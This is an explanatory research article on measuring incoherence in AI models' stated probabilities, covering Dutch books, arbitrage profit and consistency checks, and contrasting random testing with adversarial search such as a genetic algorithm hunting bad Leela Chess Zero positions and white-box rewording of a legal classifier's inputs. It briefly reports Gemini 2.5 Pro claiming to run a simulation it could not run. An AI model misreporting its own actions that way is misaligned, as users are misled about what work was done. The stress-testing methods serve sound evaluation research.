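# Incoherent AI beliefs under random testing and under attack

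## What makes an AI's probabilities incoherent, and how is the fault measured?

A set of probabilities is incoherent when no single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often give incoherent probabilities. People ask these models how likely a natural disaster, an election result or a fall in a share price is, and software can act on the answers without human review. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a support ticket that goes to the billing department whenever a model's probability that it is a refund request passes a threshold.

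Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give a simple example of incoherence in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and it gave a probability of 3%. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the death toll from that conflict would reach four figures before 2027, and it gave 10%. These answers are incoherent because both questions describe the same event, which can have only one probability.

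How serious an AI's incoherence appears depends on whether the questions are chosen at random or by an attacker. A tester who draws questions at random learns how often a model contradicts itself, and by how much on average. An attacker searches for the few worst contradictions. Comparing the two results requires an exact definition of a contradiction between probabilities and a unit to measure it in.

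### Coherence and Dutch books

An *elicited probability* is the number a model gives when asked about an event. Researchers either have the model write the number or read off the probability it assigns to a particular answer, such as "yes". As Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the number may or may not correspond to anything like a belief inside the model. The tests described here do not depend on whether it does.

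A *question set* is a group of logically related questions, and a *consistency check* is a rule that the answers must satisfy. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to a candidate who is not a Democrat, a total of 105%. An event also cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, yet the same model gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026 and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Some involve conditional probabilities, such as the rule that the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both.

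A set of answers is *coherent* if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event in the set exactly its stated probability. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses this definition. A single failed check proves that the answers are incoherent, but answers that pass one check may still break another rule.

Philosophers of probability have long linked incoherence to losing money by treating each stated probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Here we assume that the model will buy or sell at that price. A *Dutch book* is a set of such bets that loses the model money whatever happens. In the India–Pakistan case, the other side buys the contract from the model for 3 cents under one wording and sells it back for 10 cents under the other. If the event happens, the two payouts cancel, and if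 it doesn't, neither contract pays. Either way the model loses 7 cents.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows one direction by constructing a losing set of bets for violations of each axiom. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the other direction in 1955. In outline, if all the prices come from one probability distribution, every bet has an expected payoff of zero under that distribution. Any combination of the bets then also has an expected payoff of zero, so it cannot win in every outcome.

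Philosophers dispute what the theorem implies about rational belief, since a person can decline to bet. It is still useful as a test because it requires only the answers and the logical relations between the questions. A researcher can therefore check today whether forecasts about 2028 are coherent.

### Arbitrage profit

De Finetti's theorem can establish whether a set of probabilities is incoherent, but not how incoherent it is. The size of the guaranteed win is not a usable measure on its own, because anyone who can win 7 cents for certain can win 70 dollars by multiplying the bets by a thousand. For this reason, Filbry and colleagues record only whether a violation occurs and treat all violations as equally serious. This is defensible for detecting incoherence, but it rates a model that answers 50% and 51% as badly as one that answers 5% and 95%.

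Andrews and Sarkar keep the quantity and cap the stakes. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the stated probabilities and b₁, …, bₙ for the amounts staked on each event, with a negative amount for a bet against it. The *arbitrage profit* is

max over bets with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ (1ᵢ − pᵢ) ],

where 1ᵢ equals 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if not. The inner minimum is the payoff in whichever outcome is worst for the bettor, which makes it the profit that a given set of bets guarantees. The outer maximum picks the bets for which that guarantee is largest. A computer can solve this as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, when the list of possible outcomes is short.

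Their worked example concerns a share's return on the next trading day, in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges do not overlap and together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to the third figure. They add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too little. (A check that compared each narrow range with the wide one would find nothing wrong, since both are less likely than the whole.)

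The arbitrageur buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide one, which uses up the total stake of one. If the return lands in either narrow range, the arbitrageur collects a third of a unit on that contract and pays it out on the wide one. If the return lands elsewhere, no contract pays. Either way, the arbitrageur keeps the difference in price, a third of 0.0334, or about 0.0111 per unit staked.

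The same figure also measures how much the three answers must change to become coherent. Raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide one by 0.0111 gives roughly 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, which are coherent. At least one answer must change by this much, because the three changes together have to close a gap of 0.0334. In general, if the stated probabilities are made coherent while keeping the largest change as small as possible, that largest change equals the arbitrage profit.

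Half of the reason is simple. Suppose some coherent set of probabilities lies within 0.01 of the model's answer on every event, and treat those probabilities as true. Each contract's price is then off by at most 0.01, so a bettor who stakes one unit in total expects to win at most 0.01. Because a guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, no set of bets with that total stake guarantees more than 0.01.

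The other half is that the bettor can always reach the limit. In a game where the bettor chooses bets and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes, the minimax theorem shows that the result is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under that distribution, and collects that gap on average. The opponent can foresee this, so they choose the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives this proof and credits the result to earlier authors.

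For the India–Pakistan pair, the nearest coherent answer is 6.5% under both wordings. The arbitrage profit is 0.035, half of the 7-point price difference, because the bettor has to divide the stake between buying and selling. This factor of two is easy to miss when comparing figures from different papers.

### Why stakes need a common scale

A cap on total stakes is one of several conventions. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, the statisticians Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divided the sure loss by the amount a party invests in the bets, or places in escrow. They did this separately for the bookmaker who posts the faulty prices and for the gambler who exploits them. The two results appear in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999) as the bookmaker's rate of loss and the gambler's rate of profit. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), the three statisticians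 added a neutral viewpoint and compared several normalisations to see how widely the measure could vary.

The India–Pakistan pair illustrates the range. Suppose each side sets aside the most it could lose on each contract. The gambler sets aside 3 cents for the contract bought and 90 for the contract sold, and the model sets aside 97 and 10 for the same two contracts. The 7 cents is then a return of about 7.5% for the gambler and a loss of about 6.5% for the model. As a share of the contracts' combined face value, it is 3.5%, which is again the arbitrage profit.

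These differences are small, but others can reverse a ranking. Kato limits each stake separately, so the guaranteed profit is a weighted sum of the gaps to the nearest coherent set, whereas under a cap on the total stake it is the largest gap. Dragonevskiy traces the general equivalence between betting measures and distance measures to De Bona and Finger (2015). Suppose one model gives answers 2 points apart on each of ten unrelated events, and another gives answers 10 points apart on a single event. Under a cap on the total stake, the profit is 0.01 against the first model and 0.05 against the second. With a separate limit of one unit on each contract and weights of one, it is 0.20 against the first and 0.10 against the second. A figure for incoherence therefore means little unless the limits on the stakes are reported with it.

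*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* measures incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent set of beliefs, without using bets. It considers a family of loss functions, including versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and gives conditions under which the nearest coherent set is unique.

### A market in which prices move

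Paleka and colleagues handle unlimited stakes differently. A bookmaker who never changed the price would lose without limit, so they use a logarithmic market maker, a device from prediction markets whose price shifts with every trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. They measure incoherence as the largest profit the trader can guarantee by moving the prices.

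For negation the answer has a closed form. Let a be the probability stated for an event and b the probability stated for its negation. The trader moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, and chooses r so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. That condition makes the odds r/(1 − r) the geometric mean of a/(1 − a) and (1 − b)/b, which are the odds implied by each of the model's two answers. Substituting back gives

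V(a, b) = −2 log [ √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ].

If a + b = 1, the bracket equals one and V is zero. The same formula applies to two wordings of one event, with the second answer in place of 1 − b.

The measure behaves quite differently from arbitrage profit near 0 and 1, as a few pairs make plain (natural logarithms throughout).

| Stated probabilities | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic-market measure |
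|---|---|---|
| Event 0.50, negation 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Event 0.50, negation 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Event 0.89, negation 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| Two wordings, 0.465 and 0.535 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Two wordings, 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

The sums of the pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both differ from one by 0.10, and both pairs give the same arbitrage profit. The second pair is more than five times as bad on the logarithmic measure. Paleka and colleagues want this difference because they find it counter-intuitive to treat the two pairs alike. There is a good case for it when the events are rare, since moving from 3% to 10% more than triples the stated risk, while moving from 46.5% to 53.5% raises it by only about 15%.

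They count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, a limit they set to match the pair (0.5, 0.6). The India–Pakistan answers therefore fail, while an equal 7-point difference in the middle of the scale passes. In the middle, V also grows roughly with the square of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy ten times as large gives a V about a hundred times as large. A low average on one scale therefore does not imply a low average on the other.

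### Coherence is not accuracy

Neither measure shows whether the model is right. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

Conversely, a model can be calibrated but incoherent. Kato constructs a model that, asked about an event, always answers 0 or 1 and is always correct, but asked about the event's negation always answers one half. If the event happens half the time, each kind of answer is calibrated on its own, meaning that the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Yet the two answers sum to 0.5 or 1.5 on every input.

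For any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a lower Brier score whatever the outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Dragonevskiy proves a version of this known result about incoherent answers. The improvement can be tiny, though, and the coherent answers may still be badly wrong.

### What an attacker may choose

Arbitrage profit is already a worst case in one respect: for a given question set it assumes the best possible bets. When researchers report a mean, they take that best result for each question set and average it over sets that a fixed rule selected, in a wording they settled beforehand. An attacker has no reason to accept the selection or the wording. The two quantities differ in the outermost step:

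- **Average-case incoherence:** mean over sampled question sets of [ max over bets of ( min over outcomes of the payoff ) ]
- **Worst-case incoherence:** max over question sets, wordings and contexts of [ max over bets of ( min over outcomes of the payoff ) ]

Random tests and attacks both allow a choice of bets. That choice matters a good deal in practice, but it cannot explain any difference between the two.

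The choice of questions can only help the attacker. Adding events to a question set never lowers the arbitrage profit, as Andrews and Sarkar note, since the bettor is free to ignore the new ones. When they pooled separate questions about two shares, with no question linking the two, the result was the larger of the two separate profits. Under a cap on total stakes, then, one bad question set among a thousand unrelated ones fixes the profit for the entire pool. (Finding it is another matter, because the cost of checking every logical relation at once grows very quickly.)

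A model's probabilities can also vary with the wording and context of a question. Dragonevskiy separates two requirements that are easy to confuse. The probabilities for different events must fit one distribution, and the probability for any one event must stay the same across every phrasing, language or format of the question. He calls the second requirement the "law of one price", a term from finance. A model could meet the first requirement within each format and still give different probabilities for the same event across formats. Kato reports an example from the documentation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For one question, Jev gave 0.22 when the user asked for a probability, but gave the option "yes" 0.01 when the user asked for a choice between yes and no. The vendor later removed the example.

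Context includes everything else in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions, such as a remark that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and found that irrelevant details could raise incoherence roughly tenfold. Every question in a given trial carried the same note. An attacker could go further by adding a note to only some of the questions, or a different note to each.

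This freedom has a limit, because the bets cancel only if the two wordings mean the same thing. Filbry and colleagues treat "block" and "strike down" as equivalent in a question about courts and restrictions on postal ballots. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a 70% probability that the courts would block the restrictions and 60% that they would strike them down. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and on that reading the two answers are coherent. Anyone who claims that answers to two wordings contradict each other has to show that every outcome would settle both bets the same way.

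### Four ways to summarise many results

A test over many question sets yields a list of arbitrage profits, and what a reader learns from the list depends on the summary statistic. The *mean* is the average profit. The *exceedance rate* is the share of question sets whose profit is above a stated limit. A *high quantile*, such as the 95th percentile, is the profit that only a small fixed share of sets exceeds. The *maximum* is the largest profit.

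Two invented models, each tested on 1,000 question sets, show how far average and worst-case arbitrage profit can differ. Model A has a profit of 0.002 on every set. Model B is perfectly coherent on 990 sets and has a profit of 0.2 on the other ten. For a single event, a profit of 0.2 means answers 40 percentage points apart.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.002 | 0.002 |
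| Share above 0.01 | 0% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.002 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The means are identical, and Model B has the better 95th percentile. An attacker would still choose to attack Model B, using only the ten bad sets.

Published tests mostly report the mean, the exceedance rate or both. Paleka and colleagues report an average and the fraction of checks that fail their 0.01 limit, while Filbry and colleagues report a violation rate, an exceedance rate with a limit of zero. Andrews and Sarkar report a mean and counts above several limits. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the mean profit was about 0.002 per unit staked, but it was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 combinations of share and date. Even the largest value in such a test is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the test covers only the questions that the sampling rule produced, in the wording that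 the researchers used.

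## How much incoherence does random probing find?

Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen language models to forecast share prices, and all fifteen gave incoherent probabilities. The mean arbitrage profit was about a hundred times higher for the least coherent model than for the most coherent. Other researchers have found that failures are also common on questions about world events and facts, but each group counts them differently.

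### Fifteen models on share prices

Andrews and Sarkar randomly drew 50 trading days between mid-August and late December 2025, and two shares for each day. For each of the 100 combinations, the model saw the share's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and the model gave a probability for each. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. They chose this format because in ordinary use, related questions often come from different people in separate conversations.

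Their most detailed results are for GPT-OSS-120B. They asked it each question five times, calculated the arbitrage profit for each round and averaged the results. The mean over the 100 combinations was 0.002067 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001471 to 0.002737. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 combinations, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. On average, at least one of the 14 answers had to move by about a fifth of a percentage point to make them coherent. Rounding can't explain this, because the model answered to four decimal places and rounding at that level creates a profit of at most 0.00005. Chance variation explains little of it, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds.

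GPT-OSS-120B is atypical, however. It had the lowest mean profit of the fifteen models, and Andrews and Sarkar picked it for close study partly because early trials on other data suggested that it was unusually coherent. Mistral Small 3.2, an open model from the French company Mistral, had the highest mean profit, at 0.1994. For a single event, a profit of that size means two answers about 40 percentage points apart. The models in between included newer commercial ones, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. On this task, these were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

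Andrews and Sarkar asked each of the other fourteen models the questions only once, but most of the differences between models are too large to be sampling error. For 101 of the 105 pairs of models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean profit excluded zero.

Accuracy varied much less. Brier scores ran from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and only 32 of the 105 pairs differed clearly. One reason is that nobody can forecast the next day's return very well. Another is that the Brier score averages squared errors, so a single bad answer has little effect. Moving one of 14 answers 20 points away from the true probability raises the expected score by only 0.2²/14, or about 0.003.

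The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order). The training data of some newer models may have included the actual share prices, which would improve their Brier scores. This would not explain their incoherence, because a model that had memorised the outcome and answered accordingly would have an arbitrage profit of zero.

The figure for GPT-OSS-120B also depended on the question and the rest of the prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profit was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the next-day figure. Adding the company's name raised incoherence, and adding a real news headline raised it further. Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions also raised incoherence, while supplying the counts in the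 prompt lowered it.

### Forecasts of world events

Share-price questions are unusually uniform because they differ only in the range of returns. Filbry and colleagues used ordinary-language questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions about politics, economics and technology. They wrote ten question sets for each of three checks: an event and its negation, two wordings of one event, and six thresholds, each harder to meet than the last.

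They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-2.5-32B and Gemma-4-31B, an open model that Google released in 2026. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets failed for almost every combination of model and check. (The rate was much lower when the related questions shared a conversation.)

This is a strict test, because any difference counts as a failure and a series of six thresholds contains 15 pairs that could be in the wrong order. Filbry and colleagues also used a sampling temperature of 0.7, at which a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the contradictions may be due to chance. Each check used only ten sets, so each set that fails changes the rate by ten percentage points.

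The failures also differed in size. All three models failed on the question of whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. Gemini gave 35% to a blockade and 88% to no blockade, Qwen gave 20% and 90%, and Gemma gave 15% and 80%. The arbitrage profits were 0.115, 0.05 and 0.025, respectively.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had found similar contradictions in the earlier models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. When asked to forecast sporting world records in successive years, the models sometimes predicted a worse record for a later year, although a world record can never get worse. The researchers scored each type of check differently, which made the results difficult to combine.

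Paleka and colleagues replaced those scores with the logarithmic-market measure V and generated question sets automatically. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, plus others that software had generated from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned these into linked sets, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". For checks that combine unrelated questions, a language model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 with the highest ratings. This removed odd combinations, such as a question about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A language model also rejected sets that lacked the intended logical structure. Most of the models being tested then answered 500 sets for each of the ten checks, with every question asked separately.

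The table shows results on six of the checks for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models in 2024. A set fails when V is at least 0.01, the value it takes when a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

| Check | Failed, forecasting sites | Mean V | Failed, news | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 58% | 0.07 | 52% | 0.08 |
| Two wordings | 56% | 0.07 | 53% | 0.06 |
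| Event and its consequence | 27% | 0.03 | 18% | 0.03 |
| "A and B" against A and B | 24% | 0.02 | 23% | 0.03 |
| "A or B" against A and B | 48% | 0.11 | 48% | 0.05 |
| A, B given A, and both | 41% | 0.04 | 66% | 0.07 |

These are large contradictions. A model that gave an event a 50% probability in one wording and 75% in another would score a V of 0.07.

GPT-OSS-120B did far better on share prices. The pair of 50% and 60% gives an arbitrage profit of 0.05, and at most one of the 100 combinations of share and date can have reached that much. The 100 profits add up to 0.2067, and the three published counts account for at least 0.138, which leaves too little for two profits of 0.05.

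These results can't show how much models have changed in two years, because nobody in these studies asked the 2024 and 2026 models the same questions. The share-price questions came with the relevant data and a fixed format, and GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models. On world events, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma-4-31B still contradict themselves often, under a stricter definition of failure.

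### Why extreme confidence can look coherent

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) studied models' confidence in their answers to factual questions. Some questions have two steps. To say where a novel's author was born, for example, a model must identify the author and then recall the birthplace. Supplying the author's name should make the question easier, so the model's confidence should not fall.

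The researchers measured confidence by asking the model each question 16 times and taking the share of answers that matched the most common one. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was less confident on the easier question than on the harder one in 31.0% of cases. The rate for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%, but their standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points imply that each rate came from 40 questions or fewer.

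The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, because sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of confidence. If a model's true rate of agreement were 70% on both questions, it would still show less agreement on the easier one by chance about four times in ten. Matta and colleagues point out that differences between paraphrases grew when they took more samples, which suggests that noise didn't cause them, but that evidence comes from a different check.

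A fall in confidence also doesn't always show incoherence. Suppose a model is nearly sure that a novel's author was born in Paris, but it has the wrong author in mind. When the question names the real author, the model may have little idea where that person was born, so its confidence can fall without breaking any probability rule. The test's rule holds only if the model's answer to the full question depends on the correct author, which the dataset cannot guarantee.

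When Matta and colleagues asked the same model to state how likely its answer was to be right, the failure rate dropped from 31.0% to 4.9%. The rate dropped because the model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, which left little room for one value to exceed another, and not because the model had become more coherent. Checks that multiply probabilities are just as easy to pass with such values, because 1 × 1 = 1.

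The model's probabilities for competing answers were incoherent. Only one answer to a factual question can be right, so the probabilities of the different answers must sum to one. Over 16 attempts, the model often gave several different answers and was almost certain of each. On average, the sum differed from one by 5.055, which corresponds to a sum of about six.

Large disagreements look small on the probability scale near 0 and 1. Suppose a change of wording multiplies a model's odds by ten. If the odds were even, the probability goes from 50% to about 91%, and the arbitrage profit is 0.20. If they were 1,000 to 1, the probability goes from 99.90% to 99.99%, and the profit is less than 0.0005. V is also about 0.0005, far below the limit of 0.01, even though it gives extra weight to differences near 0 and 1. But if the event is that a safety system works, the model's estimate of the chance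 of failure has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Extreme confidence can also produce the worst contradictions. A model that gives an event 0% in one wording and 100% in another has an arbitrage profit of 0.5, the highest possible for two wordings. A model that nearly always answers close to 0% or 100% could therefore pass most checks by a wide margin and fail a few completely.

### Forecasts that change with new evidence

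The tests so far compare answers given on the same information. Probabilities can also be incoherent over time, if a model does not update them by the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues tested this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal, applied Bayes' rule to those estimates, and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing the answers. All five models departed from the Bayes' rule result after only a few questions when they had to reply without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with it for up to ten questions.

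Filbry and colleagues also built a simulated laboratory in which the prompt gives the model every probability it needs to identify a protein. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma-4-31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and the correct figures with reasoning. Reasoning was not enough when the problem had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation that it could not run, and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. Once it could execute code, it came close to the correct answer.

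*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measured a related fault in statistical and machine-learning models, none of them chatbots. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average probability it expects to give after seeing the next data, so a forecaster that expects to say 70% on average tomorrow should say 70% today.

The test draws imaginary data from a model's own predictions, updates the model on them and records the new forecast. It repeats this many times and compares the average new forecast with the original one. The *incoherence ratio* is the squared gap between the two, divided by the variance of the new forecasts. It is zero for a coherent model. A ratio of one means the model's systematic drift is as large as its ordinary response to new data.

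On eight datasets, exact Bayesian methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero. The median ratio was below 0.01 for logistic regression, 0.47 for a nearest-neighbour method on the regression datasets, and 0.71 for BART, a Bayesian method that combines decision trees. More accurate methods were not reliably more coherent. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight datasets, but on all five classification datasets its ratio was at least about ten times that of a generally less accurate approximation to Bayesian inference. The close match between accuracy and coherence in the share-price test may therefore not extend to other kinds of model.

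Reason and colleagues also found that similar levels of incoherence can have very different consequences. In 1,000 simulated problems, models had to choose which data to collect next. They used two formulas for making the choice, which always agree if the model is coherent. Two of the models had about the same incoherence ratio, but the formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions for one and 26% for the other. A disagreement also reduced accuracy almost nine times as much for the first model.

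### What an average depends on

Average incoherence depends on where the questions come from. On the check that compares the probabilities of A, B given A, and both A and B, o1-mini failed 41% of question sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from news articles. The source can also change whether coherence appears to go with accuracy. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, more failures on the negation check went with worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites (a correlation of 0.60), but with better scores on news questions (−0.36). Reason and colleagues found that their models ranked similarly across datasets, but the level of incoherence varied, with the ratio for one method ranging from 0.008 to 0.12.

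A model's overall failure rate depends on the mix of checks, because some are easier to pass. A consequence check allows any pair of answers in the right order, while a negation check requires an exact sum. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini would have an overall failure rate of about 26% in a test that used only the consequence and "A and B" checks in equal numbers. The rate would be 57% with only the negation and wording checks, and 46% with all ten. Each rate is correct for its own mix, but none measures the model's incoherence in general.

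**The limit for failure.** For GPT-OSS-120B, raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the failure rate from 48% to 6%. Changing the measure matters too. Paleka and colleagues also scored each set of answers by how many standard deviations it lay from the answers of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by repeated simulation. They used the same pair of answers, 50% and 60%, to set the limit for both measures, but o1-mini's failure rate on one check rose from 63% to 80% under the second measure.

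**Mean or median.** For GPT-OSS-120B, fewer than half of the combinations had a profit of 0.001 or more, so the median is below 0.001, which is less than half the mean. The median can be zero even when a model is badly incoherent on 49% of question sets. It is useful for describing a typical case, but it gives no information about the cases an attacker would look for.

Large contradictions raise the mean. On the "A or B" check, o1-mini failed 48% of the sets from each source, but mean V was 0.11 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.05 for the others, so the failures on the forecasting-site questions must have been much larger. In the share-price test, the 15 worst combinations account for at least half of the total profit.

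The share of sets above 0.01 distinguished the invented Models A and B, which had equal means. But even the shares above several thresholds can fail to distinguish two models. Models C and D, also invented, have the same mean as GPT-OSS-120B to two significant figures, and the same counts above 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

| Question sets | Profit on each, Model C | Profit on each, Model D |
|---|---|---|
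| 52 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 33 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 9 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.0787 |
| **Mean of all 100** | **0.0021** | **0.0021** |

In the worst case, Model C gives two answers for the same event that differ by about 2 percentage points, while Model D's differ by nearly 16. But Model D is perfectly coherent on more than half of the sets, so a tester who looked at only a few might well prefer it.

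GPT-OSS-120B is probably closer to Model C. One value as large as 0.0787 would push the upper end of the confidence interval above 0.003, but the published interval ends at 0.0027. Andrews and Sarkar do not give such counts for the other fourteen models. Mistral Small 3.2's mean of 0.1994 could come from contradictions of about that size on every combination, or from a mix of mild and far worse ones.

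## What does an adversary find by searching?

A tester who draws ten of Model D's 100 question sets at random has a one-in-ten chance of including the set with the large contradiction. An attacker can improve those odds by using each answer to decide what to ask next, or by looking inside the model for weak points. *Adversarial search* means choosing questions, wordings or contexts to make the incoherence as large or as useful as possible. The result depends on the *search budget*, meaning the searcher's queries, computation and access to the model. The *found worst case* is the largest incoherence that a given search finds, and a longer search may find a larger one.

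To measure how much a directed search adds to random testing, researchers have to run both on the same system. Fluri and colleagues did this in 2023 with a chess engine and a classifier of human-rights cases.

### Searching for bad chess positions

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, the rules don't depend on the board's orientation, so rotating the board 180 degrees can't change who is winning. Leela should therefore give both versions the same rating.

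For the random test, Fluri and colleagues generated positions with eight pieces, the same four for each side. For the directed test, they used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 1,000 random positions and scores each one by how much Leela's rating changes when the board is turned. It then swaps some pieces between pairs of high-scoring positions and makes a small random change to each new position, such as moving a piece, changing whose turn it is or replacing a knight with a bishop on both sides. It repeats this for at most 20 generations, then starts again with new random positions.

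Each method examined 50,000 positions, and Leela used 1,600 steps of look-ahead for each rating. The researchers ran the genetic algorithm three times to see how stable its results were.

| Difference in rating | Random test | Genetic algorithm (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| Above 0.10 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| Above 0.50 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
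| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |
| Above 1.00 | 0% | 0% in two runs, less than 0.01% in one |

The directed search found fewer small discrepancies than the random test but many more large ones. It found two or three times as many positions with discrepancies above 0.25, and between four and ten times as many above 0.50. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times more failures, which matches the first run, where 0.09% of positions were above 0.75, compared with 0.01% in the random test. The second run's 0.2% would make it about twenty times, but neither ratio is precise because the random test's 0.01% is only about five of 50,000 positions.

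A larger share of random positions than of those found by the genetic algorithm exceeded 0.05, so random positions look like the harder test by that measure. Part of their lead may come from how the researchers measured the differences. In their main random tests they took the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections of each board, while the genetic algorithm scored only the half-turn. If the random figures in the table also use all seven, each random position had more chances to show a small discrepancy, and the table understates the advantage of directed search for finding large ones.

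A difference of 1 means, for example, that Leela rates a position as a draw one way round and as a certain win the other way. If a contract paid $1 for a win and 50 cents for a draw, Leela's two ratings would price it 50 cents apart, for an arbitrage profit of 0.25. The random test found no such position among its 50,000. An earlier random test found a few, but it covered 200,000 positions and gave Leela only a quarter of the look-ahead.

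The genetic algorithm's percentages measure how many failures it finds with a given amount of search, not how often Leela makes mistakes. The algorithm breeds new positions from the worst ones it has already found, so some of the 45 or so positions above 0.75 in the first run may be near-copies of each other. Random testing would have needed about 450,000 positions to find that many.

Extra computing power reduces Leela's contradictions, but slowly. In another random test, the researchers compared its rating of a position before and after the move it recommended. Eight times as much look-ahead cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Some of these failures would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then gave Black no chance once the rook had moved.

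### Knowing which fact to reword

The genetic algorithm used only Leela's ratings. Security researchers call this *black-box* access, meaning the searcher can see the system's outputs but not its internal workings. With *white-box* access, the searcher can see both.

Fluri and colleagues used white-box access in their second comparison. They trained a classifier, built on a small language model for legal texts, to estimate the probability that a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. The classifier read each case as a list of facts in ordinary language. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each of 500 cases, then checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same.

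When they reworded a fact picked at random, the classifier's estimates were very stable. Its verdict changed in a few cases, all with an original estimate close to 50%. The classifier's final attention layer assigns a weight to each fact. When they instead reworded the fact with the highest weight, half of the "no violation" verdicts changed to "violation".

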